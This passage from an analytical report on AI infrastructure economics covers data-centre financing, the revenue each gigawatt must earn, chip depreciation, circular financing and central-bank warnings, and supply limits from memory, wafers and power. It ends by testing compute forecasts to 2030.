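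| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | The companies | The companies, banks and shareholders | Cloud, advertising and other sales | No single contract | Their shareholders |

Six of the eight depend wholly or partly on payments from OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta and the Chinese companies can repay the money from their other businesses.

The contracts give very different protection. Anthropic's TPU lease should repay most of the loan within five years, while the chips are still fairly new. Hyperion's bonds run about 16 years beyond Meta's first leases, so the bondholders rely on Meta's guarantee. SpaceX has no guarantee and could lose Anthropic's rent within months.

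### What one gigawatt has to earn

A gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion up front, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking. Running it costs another $0.9 billion a year. The table shows the yearly revenue needed to cover the running costs and repay the upfront cost with interest. It assumes that buildings last 20 years and that interest is 8 per cent a year, slightly less than the B lenders charge for Anthropic's TPUs.

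| Billions of dollars a year | Servers last 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | 8.7 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Buildings, land, substations | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Interest, yearly average | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Operation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Revenue needed | 12.2 | 10.0 | 7.7 |

Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year corresponds to a server lifespan of about five years. Epoch AI bases that lifespan partly on the depreciation periods that hyperscalers report, which critics say are too long.

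Changing one assumption at a time from the four-year case shows which matters most:

| Assumption | Favourable value | Revenue needed | Unfavourable value | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life of servers | 6 years | $7.7 billion | 3 years | $12.2 billion |
| Up-front cost | $35 billion | $9.1 billion | $44 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Interest rate | 6% | $9.4 billion | 10% | $10.5 billion |
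| Price of electricity | Half | $9.7 billion | Double | $10.6 billion |
| Life of buildings | 30 years | $9.8 billion | 15 years | $10.2 billion |

The life of the servers changes the revenue needed by $4.5 billion a year, about twice as much as the up-front cost does and four times as much as the interest rate does. The up-front cost of $35 billion is Bernstein's estimate, and the $44 billion is an earlier estimate from Epoch AI that includes $30 billion for computer hardware. If the cost were Nvidia's $60 billion and all the extra money went on servers, the revenue needed would be nearly $17 billion. But Nvidia was probably thinking of future chips, which should do more work per gigawatt and so earn more.

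Delays are also expensive. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. At the same rate, a one-gigawatt data centre would lose over $5 billion, or half a year's revenue in the four-year case.

### What developers earn per gigawatt

OpenAI's revenue was running at $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI probably had 3.5 to 4 gigawatts of capacity, so its annual revenue was about $11 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year on an estimated 2.2 to 2.9 gigawatts, or roughly $23 billion to $31 billion per gigawatt. The range is wide because Anthropic's capacity is inferred from its compute bill.

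These are probably gigawatts of facility power, which cost about a fifth less than gigawatts of IT power. Developers also have to pay staff and other costs. If compute takes 60 per cent of revenue, as it did at Anthropic in the third quarter, the requirements are:

| Billions of dollars a year per gigawatt of facility power | Servers last 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to repay the data centre | 9.6 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
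| Needed by a developer that spends 60% of revenue on compute | 16.1 | 13.1 | 10.2 |

Anthropic earns enough in every case. OpenAI's $11 billion would repay the data centres even if servers lasted only three years, but servers would have to last about six years for it to cover OpenAI's other costs too.

The owners charge more than these minimums. OpenAI paid about $14 billion per gigawatt in 2025, nearly 80 per cent above the four-year cost. At that rent, a developer spending 60 per cent of its revenue on compute needs to earn $23 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic earns at least that, and OpenAI earns about half. OpenAI's customers pay enough to cover the cost of the hardware, but its investors have to cover much of the owners' profit and OpenAI's own expenses.

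The owners' margin leaves some room for rents to fall. If servers last four years, rent could drop by 44 per cent from $14 billion before an owner failed to recover its costs. If they last three years, rent could drop by 31 per cent.

At the four-year cost, the world's roughly 40 gigawatts of AI data centres need about $315 billion a year in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about a third of that, though they used less than a fifth of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Revenue from advertising, search and other cloud customers has to cover most of the rest. Companies such as Google and Meta don't publish how much of their income comes from AI, so outsiders can't tell whether it is enough.

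### The case that demand will repay the investment

Optimists point first to how scarce compute is. In April 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open until August or September, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (Nishball, Nanos and colleagues, 2026). A one-year contract for an H100 cost $2.35 an hour, up from $1.70 in October 2025. SemiAnalysis attributed the increase to Claude Code, freely downloadable models and teams of agents, and expected prices to keep rising because it estimated that AI tools return five to ten times their cost.

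That return is hard to verify because it depends on how a company values the time its programmers save. Two other findings are better evidence: the customers Anthropic had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much with it, and Meta measured a 5 per cent gain in Instagram conversions from using GEM.

Anthropic's record over the past year also supports the claim that revenue can grow faster than compute spending, although its own revenue stopped doing so in the third quarter. OpenAI's revenue has only kept pace with its compute spending.

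AI developers pay for some data-centre capacity with investors' money, so sold-out capacity doesn't show that AI revenue can repay the investment. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, wrote in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

Sceptics also worry about falling token prices. Bizety's *The Great GPU Cascade* puts the price of a million tokens at $15 to $20 in early 2024 and $0.50 to $2 from some providers in late 2025. This exaggerates the fall in leading developers' prices, because it compares the price of a top model in 2024 with the cheapest providers' prices in 2025. Tunguz, a venture investor, argued in April 2026 that running the best models was becoming more expensive.

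Lower token prices reduce revenue only if use doesn't grow enough to make up for them. If the price falls by two-thirds in a year and use grows tenfold, revenue more than triples. But unless each chip also produces more tokens, the chips' owner will need more hardware to serve the extra use. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts took only about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, so price competition has not yet hurt the company much.

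### How long chips keep their value

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the hyperscalers in November 2025 of overstating their profits. They had lengthened the period over which they write off servers to as much as six years. Burry argued that this was too long for chips with a product cycle of two or three years, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

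The number of years over which a company writes off its servers has a large effect on reported profit. If it writes off $26 billion of servers over six years, it charges $4.3 billion a year against profit. Over three years, it would charge $8.7 billion a year. The cash it paid is the same in both cases. If it chose six years and then scrapped the servers after three, it would have to write off the remaining $13 billion at once.

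The rent for H100s rose by 38 per cent in six months. Many analysts had agreed with Burry, and most observers, according to SemiAnalysis, had expected the rent to fall steeply as Nvidia delivered more of the much faster Blackwells. Used chips held their value too. A resale price index from the company Barkr stood at 118 in March 2026, its highest level since it began at 100 in July 2024. The index compares prices for the same models over time, so a shift towards newer chips doesn't explain the rise. Some of its data are asking prices, though, which may be higher than what buyers paid.

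An H100 rented all year at $2.35 an hour earns about $20,600. Its share of the cost of the servers, network and building is about $46,000 at Epoch AI's standard prices, and running it costs about $1,100 a year. It pays for itself in about two and a half years, before interest. At the October 2025 price of $1.70 an hour, it would take nearly three and a half.

The gap between rents for new and old chips can widen because new chips are becoming more expensive rather than because old ones are losing value. By April, a B200, which is a Blackwell chip, rented for $1.80 an hour more than an older H200, and Tunguz saw the widening gap as a warning. But if a B200 rents for $5 an hour, the level he expected it to exceed in summer, the same gap puts the H200 at $3.20. The H200 would then earn nearly two-thirds as much with less than half the 8-bit speed.

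Stephen Balaban, the chief technology officer of the neocloud Lambda, dismissed the critics of long depreciation periods in a podcast quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*, but he also said there was "no question" that high demand raises the price of H100s. This effect is the main weakness in the optimists' evidence, all of which comes from a period of shortage.

A chip can also stay in use for six years and still be worth less than its owner's accounts assume. An H100 costs only about 13 cents an hour to run, so it makes sense to keep it on at almost any rent. At 50 cents an hour, it would earn about $3,300 a year after running costs. Depreciation over six years, including its share of the servers and network, would be about $5,300 a year, so the owner would lose money even if the chip were fully booked.

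A shortage of electricity could shorten a chip's useful life even while demand is strong. A Blackwell does about 1.75 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as an H100, so an owner with no spare power might replace working H100s with Blackwells to earn more from the same amount of power.

Rents for H100 chips in 2026 suggest that the chips have a useful life of more than two or three years. It is too early to confirm a life of six years, because large deliveries began in 2023 and the first of those chips will not be six years old until 2029.

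### Suppliers that finance their own customers

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which uses the money to buy from the supplier. Nvidia, for example, agreed in February 2026 to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, which runs most of its models on Nvidia chips.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 such deals since 2023, in which companies received about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt and promised to spend $1.4 trillion in return (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). They received about 68 cents of finance for each dollar they promised to spend. About 21 cents of that was equity, which doesn't have to be repaid, but the companies still need to earn enough to repay the debt and pay for the rest of the promised spending.

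According to the ECB, these deals make both companies' expected revenue look larger, because part of the demand comes from a company's own financing. The deals also affect reported profits, since Amazon and Google record gains when the value of their stakes in Anthropic rises (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

A supplier that finances its customers can lose more than sales in a downturn. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that GPU makers sometimes guarantee the chips' future value, which helps buyers borrow against them. If demand fell, the chipmaker would sell fewer new chips while having to pay out on its guarantees for old ones, and its shares in its customers would also lose value.

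Circular financing is less worrying when the customer earns money from outside the arrangement. This is largely true of Anthropic, whose revenue nearly covers its operating costs. OpenAI depends much more on new investment, some of it from suppliers.

The concentration of revenue in a few developers adds to the danger, because the failure of one could hurt even companies that have not lent to it. OpenAI and Anthropic may account for more than 40 per cent of the cloud contracts that Amazon and Microsoft have yet to fulfil. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that trouble at a company at the centre of these deals would lower its suppliers' revenue forecasts and the value of their investments, which would weaken the debt behind the deals.

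### Three counts of the commitments

In November 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the ECB and the Bank of England each published an estimate of what large technology companies have promised to pay:

| Institution | Companies | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Amazon, Google, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Leases not yet started, purchase contracts and guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
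| ECB | The same seven and Anthropic | Commitments outside the balance sheet | Over $4 trillion |
| Bank of England | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | Such commitments plus existing debt | Over $4 trillion |

The Federal Reserve's figures come from Lichtenberg (2026), *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. The Bank of England's list comes from Faisal (2026), *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. The seven companies in the Federal Reserve's count also have about $800 billion of ordinary debt.

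These totals add up payments due over many years without discounting the later ones, and the companies will receive chips, buildings or electricity for much of the money, so the totals are not estimates of losses. They can also count one project more than once. If Anthropic promises to rent capacity from Google and Google orders chips from Broadcom to supply it, the ECB's figure may include both the rental and the chip order.

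The totals show how much strong companies have promised without recording it as debt. Under American accounting rules, a company records a lease only when it can start using the asset. The ECB warns that if earnings disappoint, this debt would gradually appear on balance sheets and credit ratings would fall. Lichtenberg compares this with December 2007, when Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles back onto its own balance sheet.

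### Who holds the risk

The Federal Reserve found that companies borrowed more than $680 billion for advanced computing between January and October 2026, about five times as much as in all of 2023. This borrowing made up about 31 per cent of the bonds that highly rated non-financial companies issued that year, up from less than 6 per cent in 2023.

According to the Federal Reserve, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles (SPVs), private lenders and power utilities. This exposure includes lending to very strong companies, and the Federal Reserve still judges the banking system sound.

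Losses could reach banks indirectly. The ECB thinks euro-area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but they have close links with investment funds and other lenders that are exposed. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that opaque financing can make a sell-off worse, "as it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who can't tell which funds hold the bad loans may pull their money out of sound funds too.

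The shift to debt has already had a small effect on borrowing costs. ECB President Christine Lagarde wrote to members of the European Parliament that large bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs (Lagarde, 2026). She saw only small, temporary effects on similar companies and no significant effect on European government bonds. The Bank of England is more concerned about the effect on other borrowers and thinks AI investment may be pushing up interest rates worldwide. The Bank expects hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

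In November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value in a week and then recovered some of it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that hedge funds made some market moves worse but that little of the stress had spread to other markets. Developers and data-centre owners kept paying their debts that week, so the episode tested how markets handle falling share prices but not how lenders would handle defaults.

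Nearly all participants at the Federal Reserve's October meeting discussed the risk that returns on AI investment would disappoint, according to 财联社. The ECB warned that a boom financed by credit would probably produce excess capacity and losses for lenders even if AI transformed the economy. For instance, a developer could succeed with cheaper models while lenders to an expensive data centre lost money.

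### Comparison with the telecoms build-out of the 1990s

In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic, but traffic grew much more slowly than they expected. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their products. When prices for network capacity collapsed, companies including WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, and their lenders and suppliers lost heavily.

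The Federal Reserve thinks investment in data centres may soon outpace the telecoms boom, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). It also points out that until 2026 the hyperscalers could pay for most of their building from their own cash flow, so they needed less debt than the telecoms companies did. Of the four largest, only Microsoft can still pay for most of its building this way.

Telecoms companies left much of their fibre unused for years, but customers are competing for AI chips as soon as data centres open. A glut would therefore have to come from capacity still under construction or from a fall in demand. In a glut, AI chips would lose much of their value before demand recovered, whereas unused fibre stayed useful for decades and internet companies later bought it cheaply. The buyer of a bankrupt AI data centre could rely on only the building and its power connection to hold their value,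 and these make up about a third of the original cost.

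## Limits on further growth, and forecasts to 2030

Shortages of chip parts and of data centres with power limit how much AI compute companies can build, even as investors fear they will build too much. Chip packaging was the scarcest input at the start of 2025. Memory was the scarcest for the rest of the year and still is worldwide, while some companies are waiting for data centres.

### Packaging, memory and logic wafers

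An AI chip combines a processor, or logic die, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC makes the logic die on a silicon wafer, then uses a packaging process called CoWoS to mount the die and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's supply four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025:

| Input | Used by the four designers | When it limited AI chips most |
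|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Over 90% | Late 2024 and early 2025 |
| HBM | Over 90% | From 2025, probably through 2027 |
| Advanced logic wafers | About 12% | Probably in the next few years |

The packaging shortage eased because TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity during 2025, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month to 65,000–75,000. Memory then became scarcer, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), as designers moved to chips that carry far more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. By the second half of 2025 the four designers were taking nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), partly because export controls had shut out Chinese buyers.

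Memory rose from 52 per cent of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025. Both estimates are uncertain, and if every component's cost were at the least favourable end of its range, memory's share could have been as high as 62 per cent in early 2024 or as low as 54 per cent at the end of 2025. The growth in spending is clearer. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in component costs between 2024 and 2025.

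High-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up only about 15 per cent of the $196 billion that customers paid for AI chips in 2025. If its price doubled and chip designers passed on only the extra cost, chips would cost about 15 per cent more. Buyers would probably pay that, so the shortage limits growth mainly because designers can't get enough HBM, rather than because it costs more.

AI companies can no longer get much more memory by outbidding other buyers. Data centres will take about 70 per cent of the world's memory output in 2026, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Even if they took all of it, they would have only 1.4 times as much. Further growth has to come from new plants, which cost $15 billion to $20 billion each and take several years to build.

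### How long the memory shortage will last

SK Hynix, the leading maker of HBM, expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. Its long-term contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Its chief executive thinks 2027 will be the worst year (Roach 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). By August 2026, memory makers had already allocated much of their 2027 output (Han 2026, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*).

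*Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) described investors' worry that record spending on data centres could end in oversupply. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raised the risk of overcapacity. SK Hynix's shares lost half their value between mid-2026 and late October.

The disagreement is mostly about demand. Plants that memory makers start now will open around 2028 or 2029, however much AI companies want to buy by then. SK Hynix is spending at least a third more on capacity in 2026 than in 2025. If demand for AI chips more than doubles each year, the added capacity will not be enough, but if demand levels off, there will be too much memory when the new plants open. SK Hynix benefits when customers expect a long shortage, because they sign contracts earlier, so its contracts are stronger evidence than its forecast. However, they leave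 up to half of its capacity for those two years uncommitted.

### Logic wafers as the next limit

AI chips used at most 3 per cent of advanced logic wafers in 2023, according to *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 11 per cent across 2024 and 2025, so most of the rise came before 2025. If their use of wafers doubled in both 2026 and 2027 and TSMC added no capacity, their share would rise from 12 to 48 per cent. Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which is already in short supply. AI agents also increase demand for ordinary processors made on the same production lines.

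For now, AI companies can get wafers that would otherwise go to makers of phones and computers. TSMC reported in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, rose 20 per cent in a quarter while smartphone revenue fell 4 per cent. Rising component prices were reducing demand for consumer devices, which left more wafers for AI.

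Once that room runs out, TSMC has to build new plants, which takes two to three years each, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Developing a new manufacturing process and bringing it to high volume takes five to seven years. TSMC plans to open 3-nanometre plants in Taiwan in the first half of 2027 and in Japan in 2028, according to the market research firm TrendForce. In its October results call, TSMC brought forward an Arizona plant to the third quarter of 2027 and added another plant in Taiwan for early 2028. It is also converting older production lines.

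TSMC will spend $60 billion to $64 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, and analysts expect about $75 billion in 2027, an increase of about a fifth. Its total capacity has historically grown by less than 10 per cent a year. Dean expected wafer supply to slow the growth in AI chip production from 1.65× a year to about 1.25× after 2027, though better designs would still make each chip faster.

### Electricity, grid connections and delayed sites

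A large data centre needs a new substation and often new transmission lines. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies. It found that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years, and that grid problems could delay about a fifth of planned data centres.

Developers can shorten the wait by installing their own gas turbines, but installation took 13 months at Abilene, and xAI was sued over its turbines near Memphis.

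Local governments can also block projects, as Lordstown, Ohio, has done by banning future data centres. A developer can look for another town but must then secure land, permits and a power connection again.

Construction delays have already held back OpenAI's site in Milam County, Texas, and led Microsoft to trim its 2026 spending, though SpaceX has kept building quickly at Colossus 2.

AI chips may be selling faster than data centres are being finished to house them. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counted 23.1 gigawatts of IT power under construction at 831 sites in September 2025, including data centres not built for AI. If chip sales reach 33 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in 2026, those chips would need about 23 gigawatts. Some of the sites won't open until 2027 or later, so many of the chips would have to go into buildings started after the count,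 replace older equipment, or wait to be installed.

### Which limit binds now

TSMC told investors in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, even after it had considered power, construction and customers' finances, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the call. The company had sent a team to the United States to check on power and data-centre sites, and it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027. Many investors disagree, and Ganglani attributed the fall in AI-related shares partly to fears that delays in building data centres would slow spending.

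Chips, and memory in particular, are probably still a tighter limit worldwide than buildings. If buildings were already the main limit, customers would be cutting chip orders and memory would be easier to buy, and neither has happened. But suppliers would notice a shortage of buildings late. TSMC makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and installation takes another quarter or two. Chips from a wafer started today will therefore be due to go into service in seven to ten months, and the building meant for them may not be ready by then.

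The first limit on growth also varies by company. Microsoft has been short of finished data centres, while Huawei is short of memory and advanced manufacturing but not electricity. Finance is unlikely to be the first limit for the leading American developers in the near term.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic run out of other companies' compute

The two leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a growing share of it, and that share can't keep rising for long.

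Epoch AI illustrated this in May 2026 with a simple calculation. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33, each year:

share after t years = 20% × 1.33ᵗ

| Years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

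The share doubles in about 2.4 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.33) and would pass 100 per cent after 5.6 years, which is impossible. Growth in other users' compute would slow before then, from 175 per cent in the first year to 28 per cent in the fifth.

The result depends heavily on the difference between the two growth rates:

| Growth of the two developers | Growth of the world's stock | Time for the share to double | Time from 20% to 80% |
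|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 3× a year | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4× a year | 2.7× a year | 1.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 3× a year | 2.7× a year | 6.6 years | 13 years |

World growth of 2.7× is more likely for 2026. If the two developers still quadrupled their compute each year, they would reach 80 per cent in mid-2029.

They would probably hit a limit before that. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's compute and need much of it for their own models and products. The five leading developers together used 38 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If all five increased their use a third faster than the world's total grew, they would need all of it within three and a half years.

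After that, OpenAI and Anthropic could grow only as fast as the world's total compute, so for their compute to keep quadrupling each year, the total would have to quadruple too. Somala found that chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year, so spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold (4 ÷ 1.49) every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

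A slowdown would not stop progress. The stock of compute can grow for years on constant spending because each year's chips are better. Developers can also find more efficient ways to train models. If the two companies' revenue stops growing faster than the rest of the industry's, their share may never come near 80 per cent.

### Testing the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, appeared in April 2025 with a compute forecast by Dean. He estimated the world's stock of AI compute at 10 million H100e in March 2025 and expected 100 million by December 2027, which he described as growth of 2.25× a year. He got this rate by multiplying yearly gains of 1.35× in chip efficiency and 1.65× in production, and he treated packaging and HBM as the limits on production.

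The actual figures here are Epoch AI's estimates and projections based on them. Dean gave only year-end figures, so the September value assumes steady growth between them.

| | Dean's forecast (H100e) | Estimated stock (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.7 million |
| End of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| September 2026 | 33 million | 42 million |
| End of 2026 | 40 million | 53 million, on trend |
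| End of 2027 | 100 million | 137 million, on trend |

Dean started higher because he included about 2 million H100e from before 2023, but by September 2026 the stock had already passed his figure for the end of 2026. To reach 100 million H100e by December 2027, the stock has to grow 2.4× in 15 months, or 2.0× a year. That would take average sales of 11.6 million H100e a quarter, compared with about 9 million in the third quarter of 2026. If sales keep growing at 2.5× a year, the stock will pass 100 million in the third quarter of 2027.

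The forecast looks less cautious if it counts only chips in service. Assuming a one-quarter delay before chips enter service, about 33 million H100e were running in September 2026, which matches Dean's path exactly. Running compute would have to grow 2.4× a year to reach 100 million on time, still slightly slower than the present trend.

Dean's assumptions about supply were also fairly accurate. He expected packaging capacity to double each year, faster than TSMC itself planned, and in 2025 it grew about 1.9-fold. His forecasts for electricity and spending were less accurate. He expected AI data centres to need 29 gigawatts and $600 billion of spending in 2026. By late 2026 they already had around 40 gigawatts, and the largest companies were on course to spend over $900 billion, though some of that pays for warehouses and ordinary servers. Compute has arrived a little sooner than he forecast,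 but each unit has needed more power and probably more money.

### Capital spending in 2027

TrendForce expects the combined capital expenditure of nine companies to exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027, 60 per cent more than in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The nine are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The total includes spending unrelated to AI. The forecast starts from $957 billion in 2026, about 5 per cent more than the sum of two earlier estimates, $770 billion for the five American companies and $139 billion for 13 Chinese ones.

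The most important assumption is that the companies can keep raising money. If the four largest American companies also increased their spending by 60 per cent, it would reach about $1.2 trillion. Their operating cash flow is running at about $740 billion a year. Even if it grew by 29 per cent, as Amazon's has, they would need over $200 billion more from lenders, shareholders or their reserves.

Past forecasts of this kind have been too low. Early in 2026, Arnold reported expected spending of close to $750 billion for 14 companies that year, less than TrendForce now expects from nine. Analysts had raised their forecasts for those companies' 2027 spending by 56 per cent in six months. The companies' results in early 2027 will be the first real test of TrendForce's forecast, because they usually include spending plans for the year. If those plans imply growth of only 20 or 30 per cent, the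 forecast will probably be wrong.

Higher spending may also buy less compute than expected. If performance per dollar rises by 49 per cent, 60 per cent more spending would buy 2.4 times as much computing power as in 2026. If it rises by only 30 per cent, the older rate, the same spending would buy 2.1 times as much, and rising memory prices could reduce that further.

### The developers' own plans

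OpenAI's plans, which combine internal targets with signed contracts, include a goal of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI interprets this as perhaps 12 gigawatts, which would mean growth of 2.5× a year from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Reaching OpenAI's goal of 30 gigawatts in 2030 would then require growth of only about 36 per cent a year. If computing power per watt keeps rising by 40 per cent a year, OpenAI's computing power would roughly double each year, half its recent growth factor. OpenAI's targets therefore already include the kind of slowdown that Epoch AI predicts.

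Whether OpenAI meets its 2027 target depends mostly on suppliers finishing on time. The seven Stargate sites add up to a little over 9 gigawatts, but most aren't expected to open fully until the end of 2028. To meet the target, OpenAI therefore has to get much of its growth from Microsoft, Amazon and other cloud providers. It will probably miss the target if it ends 2026 with much less than 5 gigawatts.

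Outside forecasts put Anthropic's capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026 as well, up from the 1.4 gigawatts OpenAI estimated for a year earlier. These forecasts now look too high, because Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill suggests 2 to 3 gigawatts, which it would have to double in a few months. Anthropic uses cheaper Google and Amazon chips, so the bill may understate its capacity, but probably not by that much.

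### Electricity and compute in 2030

In *Energy and AI*, the IEA projected that data centres of all kinds would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 415 in 2024. It based the projection on expected server deliveries and the servers' power consumption. Its most important assumption is that electricity use by AI servers grows about 30 per cent a year.

At an average load of 70 per cent, 945 terawatt-hours a year corresponds to about 155 gigawatts of capacity. The following table shows what AI data centres alone might need. It assumes that chips sold in 2026 need about 1 kilowatt of facility power per H100e, that computing power per watt rises 40 per cent a year for later chips, that a gigawatt costs $30 billion, and that no chips retire.

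| Yearly spending on AI data centres | Stock at the end of 2030 (H100e) | Facility power needed | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the 2026 level | 380 million | 190 GW | $1.0 trillion |
| Rises 80% in 2027, then stays level | 640 million | 290 GW | $1.7 trillion |
| Rises 80% every year | 2.1 billion | 730 GW | $9.9 trillion |

The yearly additions of compute keep growing at 2.5× only in the last row. That growth would require power equal to more than half of the 1,350 gigawatts of generating capacity that Dean expected the United States to have in 2027. Growth at the present rate until 2030 is therefore very unlikely without an extraordinary expansion of power supply.

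Even the first row exceeds the IEA's projected total for all data centres. Either spending on AI data centres will fall below its 2026 level, many chips will sit unused for lack of power or be retired early, or data centres will use more electricity than the IEA projected. If AI data centres pass 100 gigawatts before the end of 2028, the IEA's projection will almost certainly be too low.
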